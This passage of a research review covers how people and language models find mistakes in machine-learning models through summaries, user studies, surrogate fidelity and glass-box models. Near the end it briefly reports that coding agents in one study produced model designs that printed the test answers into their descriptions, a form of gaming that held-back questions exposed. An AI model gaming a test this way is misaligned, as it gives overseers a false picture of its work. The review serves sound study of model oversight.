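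The causal test confirmed nine of the ten cues on the final list for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough training. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, affected neither model. Its odds ratio was 10, so anyone who read a summary of the data would probably have put it near the top of the list of the classifiers' faults.

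On film reviews and similar texts, UNMASK found words that strongly predicted positive or negative sentiment, but confirmed none of the 13 that it could test. This means that the classifiers didn't depend on particular words beyond the sentiment they express, which is what the task requires. The classifiers could still have used words like "terrible", because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, which the classifier can use instead.

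The edits can also introduce errors. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When several cues occurred together, GPT-4o usually removed them all at once, so Δp may overstate each cue's effect.

UNMASK also uses the confirmed cues to retrain the classifier. It groups the training examples by their correct label and whether they contain a cue, then uses these groups to reduce the classifier's reliance on the cue. With the most effective method, BERT's accuracy rose from 52% to 65% on a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. On a separate toxic-comment task, BERT's accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier method reached 70.1% using groups that people labelled by hand.

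For this second task, a stricter version of the causal test rejected one of ten cues for BERT. Including it anyway gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.7%. The difference of 1.2 points is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the extra, harmless cue did little damage in retraining. Such a cue would matter more to someone switching features off by hand, because each mistake could remove something useful.

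UNMASK found these cues without needing anyone to suspect a bias or take part in the search. But Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which cues each model uses, and the language model that proposed the cues may also have read about these biases in its training data. The toxic-comment task gives somewhat better evidence of discovery. UNMASK found terms for six of the eight demographic groups labelled in that dataset, missing only "male" and "female", while a simple search for predictive single words found only insults.

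UNMASK can find only biases that can be expressed as rules about the surface of a text, such as counting words or detecting a heading. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses biases about topic or style. Sparse features might capture some of these, but a person would have to work out what each feature means and test that interpretation on new texts.

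## User studies of people looking for mistakes nobody told them about

A supervisor who has worked out what a feature means must still notice that the model should not use it. In the studies described so far, people rarely had to do this unaided. FIND's workers only sorted word clouds into classes, and the researchers who tested SHIFT had built the biased dataset themselves. The simulated supervisor in explanatory guided learning had the true labels. In other experiments, researchers gave people a faulty model without describing the fault and recorded what they noticed.

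Participants in these experiments saw summaries of a whole model, explanations of single predictions, or lists of errors, and a result for one may not hold for the others. A summary can show a fault without anyone having to pick an example that reveals it, but the reader has to spot the fault among everything else in the summary.

### Data scientists reading plots of an income model

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with readable curves, and five had boosted decision trees and SHAP. Both tools produced charts for the whole model and for single predictions.

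The researchers had planted four faults in the census data without telling the participants. One was an age error that made predicted income spike at 38, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues later used the same error in their simulation. The researchers had also divided federal workers among three labels ("Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt."), included education twice under different names, and cut weekly working hours into arbitrary bands.

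Each participant then answered questions about the affected features, such as how age related to income. The researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. Even so, participants noticed a problem in only 11 of 44 possible cases: four noticed the problem with age, three the repeated education feature, three the arbitrary bands, and one the duplicate job labels.

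Participants did better on two other issues. Ten saw a problem with using a model today that was trained on 1994 data, and eight recognised that 20 errors were too few to show how to improve it. An experienced data scientist could reach both conclusions without studying the plots, so the published average of 2.5 of the six issues noticed overstates how useful the plots were.

The participants were confident, on average rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One of them pointed out the spike at 38 and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person saw the fault in the plot but accepted it as a fact about income.

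### A visible formula for apartment prices

A readable model can also make people less likely to correct a wrong prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. All the workers saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

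The crucial test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, workers who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than workers who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Workers who saw a formula with only two inputs were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood the model reasonably well.

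However, the workers were pricing one apartment at a time and had not been asked to judge the formula, whereas a supervisor in explanatory guided learning looks for a rule that is wrong. The researchers did examine the formula for mistakes. They saw from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the difficult apartments accordingly. They remark that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black-box model. Contradict the Machine, which asked workers to break a rule, was also closer to the supervisor's task than the pricing task was.

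### Health workers repairing a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested global explanations on 70 people who had cared for diabetes patients as nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants or trainees. The model was a random forest that predicted diabetes from eight inputs. Its data came from 768 patients and had several defects, including an abnormally high number of zeros.

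One group saw decision rules and a ranking of the inputs by importance. Another saw summaries of the training data, with distributions, extreme values and a quality score. A third saw both. Everyone had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from its starting 80%. They could remove inputs, exclude patients with extreme values, or apply automatic corrections, and then retrain the model.

Of the 18 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 16 improved the model. Bhattacharya and colleagues report success rates of 59% for people who saw only data summaries and 40% for those who saw only rules and importance, but these percentages fit the stated group sizes, 25 and 27 respectively, only if they are swapped. The final accuracies of these two groups did not differ significantly. The group that saw both kinds of explanation did significantly better than either, although its members found the task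 more demanding.

The rules may therefore be more useful when people can compare them with the data. But participants could improve the accuracy score without discovering a fault themselves. They could try one change after another and keep whichever scored best, and the screen for automatic corrections listed defects in the data for all three groups. The study also had no group without explanations. It is better evidence about which displays help people improve a model than about whether people find mistakes nobody told them about.

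One of 30 other health workers interviewed may have begun to discover a problem when they wondered about the many zeros and suggested that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system". The same reasoning applies to the heart rates recorded as zero in the pneumonia data. More than half of those interviewed found rules and importance scores insufficient by themselves. They tended to rely on their own knowledge of diabetes to decide which inputs mattered.

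### Heat maps, concept scores and influential images

Adebayo and colleagues ran the most direct test of the difference between confirming a suspicion and forming one, because they told only one of two groups of participants about possible spurious features. They trained models to recognise dog breeds and made some depend on a planted tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

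Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw heat maps, concept scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on a concept someone chose to test, such as floppy ears. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
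|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a hint, no explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores did have some effect. Participants who saw them gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. A rating of 3 may reflect real doubt, but it doesn't show that anyone identified the tag, which they would need to do to correct the model.

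When participants were given a hint, only concept scores led them to lower their rating of the faulty model to 2. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that concept scores work if people already know what to look for and the feature is visible. But the hint also lowered the normal model's rating by a point, so the gap between the two ratings stayed the same. The hint may have made people stricter rather than better at telling the models apart.

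Concept scores are also limited for finding unknown mistakes because somebody has to think of a concept before testing it. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Heat maps also gave false alarms. The researchers added the tag to dog photographs and ran a normal model on them. Four heat-map methods still produced maps much like the one expected from a model that relies on the tag, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. A supervisor who trusted these maps might try to correct a fault the model did not have.

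*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features after all, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this. A high score would be encouraging, but the income study shows that people can miss a fault even when they look at evidence of it.

These results may not apply to summaries of a whole model. With SpRAy's clusters, for example, a reader could see the tag on many images at once, without anyone having to pick a tagged image first.

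### Lists of errors

Slice discovery algorithms search labelled data for groups of similar inputs on which a model makes many errors. A person then has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. The participants were 15 computer science students with some background in machine learning or computer vision. The model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. The researchers planted no faults, so the students were looking for errors that had arisen naturally.

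Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described the kind of image on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

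When the groups were random collections of errors, 35% of the descriptions were correct. When an algorithm formed the groups, 49% were correct with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino, though only Domino's improvement over random groups was statistically significant. People can therefore find real weaknesses without a hint if software groups the errors well.

However, descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select too many errors from within a group. Suppose a model misses 20% of all trains and 20% of trains in snow, so it misses 20 out of 100 snowy trains. If an algorithm puts those 20 together, anyone who sees them will blame the snow. The 80 snowy trains that the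 model detected would show that it misses trains in snow no more often than other trains.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from the two algorithms. One student wanted to retrieve other images to check a description. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people do this and that search for counterexamples to their descriptions.

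A supervisor reading a rule list has to decide which predictions are wrong, whereas in an error list the labels have already identified them. But a faithful rule describes how the model treats all the snowy trains, including the ones it detects.

### Why people missed the faults

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause, and that the visible weights might have distracted workers from the apartment's strange layout. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, workers had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the formula with only two inputs guessed most accurately, so they may have anchored on a number that was too high.

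In the third experiment, 1,000 workers priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. This fits both explanations, because the workers had looked at each apartment without distraction and had their own price as an anchor.

The fourth experiment, with 800 workers, left out the step of guessing the model's prediction. Among workers who got no warning, those who saw the weights still corrected the model less. Other workers saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them the weights made no significant difference. The effect therefore didn't depend on the guess, and drawing attention to the apartment removed it. The evidence that the workers had too much information is weaker, because the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether they caught these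 mistakes, and even two visible weights seem to have been enough to distract them.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested for over-trust in a survey of 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took some account of what the charts showed. But they were no more likely than the others to mention a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Of all participants, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable rating.

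Some respondents found plausible explanations for the rearranged charts. One described a married, college-educated white person working full-time in the private sector, and concluded that a high income "makes actual sense". The participant who accepted the spike at age 38 did so without an explanation. Such remarks show that people rationalise odd patterns, but none of these experiments measured how many faults they miss as a result. Explaining a pattern can also be useful, as in the pneumonia project, where the doctors' plausible explanation for the asthma rule showed why the rule was dangerous.

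In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) propose a more general cause, satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. In an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners, those who had static charts from an additive model or SHAP spent a fifth as much time on the task as a control group without them. Their answers about the data and the model were also 17% less accurate.

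The questions resembled one in which a model predicted that a 37-year-old passenger on the Titanic would survive. Participants had to choose a change that would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare would reverse it. Raising the passenger's age to 70 is a plausible answer because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it would not reverse the prediction for this passenger, who was travelling first class.

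The experiment had a control group, so it is good evidence that charts can leave people with a worse understanding of a model. Satisficing is a less certain explanation. The researchers varied the tools, and people might have worked quickly because they trusted the charts, found them tiring, or thought the analysis was already done. The questions also tested how well people understood a model, not whether they could find a hidden fault.

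None of these studies isolated the effect of domain knowledge, which would require giving the same task to people with and without it. In the income study, a lack of domain knowledge can't explain why 10 of the 11 data scientists missed the duplicate job labels, because anyone who reads English could recognise them as three names for the same group.

### Whether training, better displays or experts would help

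Practice can help people recognise a particular fault. After practising with feedback, the crowd workers in the study by Chen, Johnson and colleagues detected the age error more reliably with explanations than without. But they had practised on that same error, so the result is little evidence that training would help people notice faults nobody has anticipated.

The evidence is mixed on whether general experience helps. In the survey by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical charts. In the later experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not protect people from plausible but wrong answers.

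In the most recent comparison, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) asked 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists to explore the Titanic data with SHAP and then answer ten questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Their working habits differed more clearly. Novices examined the charts thoroughly and used them to guide their exploration, while experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively. An expert's caution might help expose a bad rule, but someone who skims a summary could also miss the only line that reveals it. The questions tested how well people read the charts, so the study can't show which habit is better for finding faults.

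Naqvi and colleagues also had to discard their first round of participants. Most knew less than their screening test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions. Researchers who want to measure what people can find unaided will now need to check for AI use.

Better displays make models easier to read. In the 2020 survey, people who used additive models read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. But in the 2024 experiment, interactive dashboards did not solve the problem and took more effort to use. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident, more sceptical and less satisfied with the tool's usability. A display that feels easy to use may therefore encourage people to stop looking too soon.

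The price experiments suggest asking people for their own judgement first. A supervisor could write down how asthma should affect the risk of pneumonia before seeing the model's rule, and then compare the two. Automatic warnings could also help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. That would catch an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but not the asthma rule, because it applied to many ordinary patients.

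Domain experts have an obvious advantage when a mistake contradicts specialist knowledge. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a clinical user study in which doctors found additive models interpretable. Doctors also explained the asthma rule, but only after the pneumonia team had picked it out and asked them. The health workers in the diabetes study had to choose their own changes, but 63 of the 70 were under 30, and nobody without medical experience did the same task. To measure how much expertise helps, researchers would need to give doctors and other readers the same faulty summary without pointing to any part of it.

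## Mistakes that a summary of the model leaves out

The data scientists in the income study missed faults that their charts showed. A surrogate can also omit a fault, and then even an attentive expert cannot find it by reading the surrogate.

Suppose a pet classifier labels 10,000 photographs, of which 300 show white dogs. It confidently labels all 300 "cat" and gets everything else right. A surrogate uses the rule "a long snout means dog, anything else means cat", which happens to be correct for all 10,000. The surrogate and the classifier agree on 9,700 photographs, so fidelity is 97%. The supervisor reads a correct rule and doesn't learn that the classifier mislabels white dogs.

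A surrogate trained to copy the classifier can be right where the classifier is wrong. An exception for white dogs would remove only 3 percentage points of disagreement between the two, and the software leaves the exception out if the penalty for another condition is higher than that. Colour may also be missing from the surrogate's inputs, for instance because somebody chose a list of body parts instead.

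A surrogate can also contain a bad rule that the classifier doesn't follow. Suppose the classifier recognises white dogs correctly, but the surrogate has the rule "white means cat" because nearly all the white animals in the sample are cats. The surrogate is wrong about the 300 white dogs, and its fidelity is again 97%. The supervisor responds to the rule by sending in photographs of white dogs, but the classifier already labels these correctly, so the correction is wasted. Some of the crowd workers who received imprecise rules for film reviews probably wasted effort this way.

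The fidelity score is the same in both cases, but people can learn more by looking at the disagreements. Software can run the surrogate and the classifier on unlabelled photographs and show the ones they classify differently. Here it would show 300 white dogs, and anyone could see which model was wrong.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured similar effects in neural networks that predict amounts instead of categories. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in the real costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%. Many of the surrogate's errors were therefore its own, not the network's, and a supervisor would have wasted effort correcting them.

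The opposite happened with California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of incomes and tested it on the top 10%. The surrogate matched the network about as well there as in the middle range, but its typical error was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the network, so judging the network by this summary would have overstated its accuracy. In the bottom 10% of incomes, the surrogate accounted for only 29% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with about 65% in the middle range. A fidelity score measured on familiar data may therefore not hold for unfamiliar inputs, where confident mistakes are common.

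### Fidelity for small groups

Overall fidelity is an average, so it guarantees little for small groups. If overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share s of all cases, fidelity within the group can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/s,

or zero if this is negative. With F at 97%, a group that contains half of all cases has a fidelity of at least 94%. For a group with a tenth of the cases the minimum is 70%, and for one with 3%, like the white dogs, it is zero.

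Low fidelity is also more likely in small groups, because a summary limited to a few rules can usually match the model on more cases by describing larger groups.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, then fitted both additive models and small decision trees to each as surrogates. None of the models had sex or race as an input. For surrogates of the neural networks, the table shows how many percentage points below average fidelity was in the group with the lowest fidelity.

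| Prediction | Cases | Groups | Additive surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | 5, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | 2, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | 2, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are small, but the gap for law students is 13.5 points. In a similar run on that dataset, the additive surrogate agreed with the network 92.7% of the time on average, so a gap that size would mean about 79% agreement for one group. The network's own accuracy was 17.7 points below average in its worst group. The published figures don't show whether this was also the group with the worst summary. If it was, a supervisor would have had the least reliable summary for the students the network got wrong most often.

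Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that rare groups may be harder to imitate, but their results only partly support this. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate, the surrogate imitated the model worst on the smallest group in 6 cases, the largest in 7, and neither in 3. Most of these comparisons involve only two groups, neither as rare as the white dogs, so they are a weak test of what happens to a group with 3% of the cases.

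Retraining the trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably close the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure fidelity for each group and tell users about any differences. Measuring fidelity by group helps only with groups someone has thought to check. For unanticipated mistakes, it would make more sense to have software cluster the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree, since nobody has to name the group in advance.

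### Effects that cancel out in an average

A curve can hide a fault even if the software calculates it perfectly. For a model that isn't additive, analysts often draw a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value of one feature:

f̄(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ).

The software sets the feature to x for all N people, leaves each person's other features cᵢ as they are, and averages the model's predictions f. It then repeats this for other values of x.

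Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for patients who don't take a certain medicine. Taking the medicine raises the predicted risk to 30% for half of the patients and lowers it to 10% for the other half. The average is 20% with or without the medicine, so a plot of the average predicted risk is flat. If the medicine has no effect on anyone, the model is wrong about every patient who takes it, but a doctor who expects no effect would see nothing wrong in the plot.

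Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrated this with 1,000 artificial examples generated by

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise.

The term in square brackets is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Each unit of X₂ therefore lowers Y by 5 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 5 when it is not, and the two cases are equally common. They trained boosted trees on these examples, and the partial dependence plot for X₂ was almost flat. They then drew a separate curve for each example, in what they call an individual conditional expectation plot, and the rising and falling lines were easy to see.

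The same thing happened to a lesser degree with real data on house prices in Boston. On average, the predicted price of homes in a neighbourhood hardly changed with their age, but in the individual curves it rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. These differences were as large as 14% of the full range of prices.

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls the problem aggregation bias and lists as remedies individual curves and separate average curves for regions where the effect is more uniform. A clinical guide, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), likewise recommends adding individual curves or splitting the plot by a second feature. In *GRANITE* (2026), a model of bicycle rentals used its working-day feature only in combination with other features, so measures that include such combinations ranked the feature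 differently from measures that leave them out. Dividing the data into three regions greatly reduced the differences between individual and average curves.

A reader of individual curves still has to work out which other feature separates the rising lines from the falling ones. Software can search every pair of features, but the pneumonia data also has 15,180 possible groups of three features. The glass-box pneumonia model avoids this problem because a reader can see every term it contains.

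Partial dependence plots can also suggest faults that don't matter. When two features are related, setting one to the same value for everybody creates combinations that never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. The model's answers for these cases still count towards the average. Accumulated local effects plots avoid this problem.

### Different summaries with the same fidelity

Two surrogates that each match a model on 97% of cases must give the same answer on at least 94%, but they can use different rules to reach it. If almost all the white animals in a sample are cats, "white means cat" and "a short snout means cat" will both fit the classifier's answers well. A supervisor will object only if they see the colour rule.

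Chance can decide which rule appears in a summary. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) fitted a decision tree to the same random forest 100 times, using new artificial inputs each time. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time whether the limit on inputs per split was 10,000 or a million. At a limit of a million, all 100 trees had the same structure, but at the lower limits the structure varied from run to run.

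Zhou and colleagues also summarised a model that diagnoses severe depression from 88 questions. The tree uses at most five questions per patient and matches the model's output about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 artificial patients per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports that trees fitted to one model of diabetes risk were more alike when the method used more samples.

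A supervisor can guard against this by fitting several summaries and reading the rules that differ between them. But summaries that agree can still be incomplete, because they could all leave out the same 300 white dogs.

More data won't fix a surrogate that uses different features from the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. If so, the surrogate could match the scores well by using a rule about race that COMPAS doesn't contain. Telling the developers to remove race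 would then change nothing. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system.

Balagopalan and colleagues also cite research in which misleading summaries, produced on purpose, won users' trust.

### Detail and readability

Adding rules can make a summary more complete, but it doesn't guarantee higher fidelity. In *ReasonX* (2026), a three-level tree, which has at most eight rules, matched a boosted-tree model of income on 92.1% of cases. A deeper tree would match it more closely but produce more complicated rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of summarising classifiers of connected data. On one dataset, the better method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the other reached only 78.6%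 with 318 rules, which would take more than five hours to read at a minute each.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 crowd workers and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a practice test and stayed attentive. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would alter the outcome.

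Each additional line of rules added about one second to the time readers took to answer, and each additional term in a rule's outcome added about two. Each new concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six. Naming these combinations instead of writing them out in full slowed readers by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one. Repeating a condition in several rules had no clear effect. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

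A supervisor looking for an unanticipated mistake would probably need more than one second per line, because they have to judge every line, while these readers could scan for the one that applied to the case in front of them. The questions about changing a fact are closest to this work because a supervisor has to imagine a case that would break the rule. Participants generally took longest on these questions and answered them less accurately than questions that only required applying the rules. The time needed to learn new concepts also matters for neural networks, since a reader has to learn what each feature means before judging how the network uses it.

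Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that a surrogate can be both simpler and more faithful if it covers only a small region. This supports Popordanoska and colleagues' proposal to let supervisors zoom in on suspicious rules. But "a long snout means dog" doesn't look suspicious, so a supervisor would have no reason to zoom in on it. Software could instead zoom in wherever the surrogate and the model disagree most, and add a local rule such as "but white dogs are labelled cats".

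### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people should not have to rely on surrogates when a decision has serious consequences. She reasons that a summary that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any summary worth having alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. If the summary agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in one case in ten, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust either one. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

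Rudin's alternative is a glass-box model. For data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, Rudin reports that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

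There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Rudin argues that when many different models are about equally accurate on a dataset, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. The pneumonia data fits this argument, since the additive model did at least as well on it as random forests and boosted trees.

The argument about surrogates is right in principle but overstates the practical difficulty. Anyone who can run the model can check whether the summary gives the same answer for a particular case, so they can often find where the summary is wrong. They can't tell as easily whether the model and the summary reach the same answer for the same reason, as the COMPAS dispute shows. The guarantee for explanatory guided learning, which allows up to twice the surrogate's worst error, has the same weakness because it covers only differences in answers.

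In a glass-box model the fault is always visible, but someone still has to notice it, and in the income study people often didn't. Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to build, which Rudin considers worthwhile for serious decisions. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that prefer an opaque model to at least report how accurate a readable one would be.

### Images and text

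The case is harder to make for images because a short rule about pixels means nothing to a reader. Rudin's answer is a neural network that compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of images it selected during training. To identify a sparrow, it might compare the bird's head and throat with those of known sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities. People can look at the prototypes and weights that the network actually uses in its calculation. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

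This design could reveal some of the faults described earlier. If a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, one of its prototypes for "horse" might be a picture of the tag. But only the last step of the calculation is readable, because an ordinary neural network still calculates the similarities. A reader can see that the model treats two patches as similar, but not whether the reason is the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or the blur behind the bird.

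Lee and colleagues discuss another design, the concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concepts that experts have named and then bases its answer on them. For knee X-rays, predictions of arthritis improved significantly when experts corrected the model's output. But experts have to supply the list of concepts, and a list made for one task often doesn't suit another. The list wouldn't include a hospital tag, since nobody considers it a sign of arthritis. The network could still use the tag to estimate a listed concept, such as bone damage, and the readable part of the model would look sensible.

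Simple text classifiers, such as the logistic regression in Contradict the Machine, can be glass-box models, although a large vocabulary makes the list of weights long. The same approach doesn't work for large language models, whose outputs depend on the order and context of words. Nobody has built a readable model with comparable abilities, so Rudin's advice can't be applied to them yet. People who want to inspect a large language model have to use partial summaries, such as sparse features.

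Lee and colleagues point out that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it, and that several features can seem to explain the same behaviour. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in a model's activations on chat conversations, but which did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A supervisor should therefore test a feature on the kind of text the model will process in use before switching it off.

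## Language models as readers of the summary

People often miss faults that a summary shows, so researchers have tried having language models read it instead. UNMASK used one to propose superficial cues to test, and other software searched the concept circuits of image models for suspicious features. Since 2023, researchers have also given language models a description of an entire model and asked what is wrong with it, intending a person to review the findings.

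### Additive curves as text

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) tried this on the pneumonia data with GPT-4, which was then a new language model from OpenAI. They wrote out each curve of an additive model as a text list of intervals, each with a score. For example, ages 18 to 50.5 had a score of −0.467. The whole model was 43,592 tokens (word fragments) long, more than GPT-4 could process at once, but the longest curve was only 2,345. GPT-4 therefore summarised the curves one at a time and used those summaries to describe the whole model.

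Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested how well two language models read curves. GPT-4 identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 9. GPT-4 also read 64 of 75 values correctly, against 3 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of 50 others in the same group, most of which rose or fell almost throughout.

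GPT-4 could read a score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Asked about the average 82-year-old pneumonia patient, it found the right score for age, 0.29, and converted it to a 57.2% risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues called this answer correct, but it leaves out the model's constant. With a constant of about −2.1, the total is −1.81 and the risk is about 14%. Only about 11% of the patients died, so 57% should have looked suspicious.

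GPT-4 also ranked the most surprising curves. It flagged the albumin curve for including negative levels, which are impossible, and the creatinine curve for showing a drop in risk at high levels. It suggested that the drop may have occurred because few patients had such levels or because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A clinician rated the creatinine answer accurate and potentially useful. The list of six inputs did not include asthma, the best-known fault in these data.

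Background knowledge lets a language model recognise that a curve contradicts medicine, but the model can also answer from that knowledge without reading the curve. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about a pneumonia model without showing it the model, it invented five surprising findings, including a lower death rate among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to look at. Bordt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by swapping the effects of being male and female in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 described the swapped effects and called them counterintuitive, so it was not just repeating the history of the disaster. Bordt and colleagues advise treating such findings as hypotheses for experts to verify. Neither paper includes a test of how many planted faults GPT-4 would miss.

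### Summaries written for a language model

Later, in *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent predictive models whose printed descriptions a language model could use. To score a design, they gave a language model only the description and asked, for instance, what the predictive model would output for a certain input. On tests held back from the design process, the language model passed 49% for a standard additive model and up to 78% for the new designs.

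Some designs printed the answers to the original test questions in their descriptions, and the held-back questions exposed this cheating. Others print a simplified equation but predict with a more precise formula. The printed equation is then a surrogate and can omit a fault in the model, even though the model was supposed to be readable. The tests also measure only whether a language model can work out what the described model will do, not whether it notices when that behavior is wrong.

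### Reading weights compared with running tests

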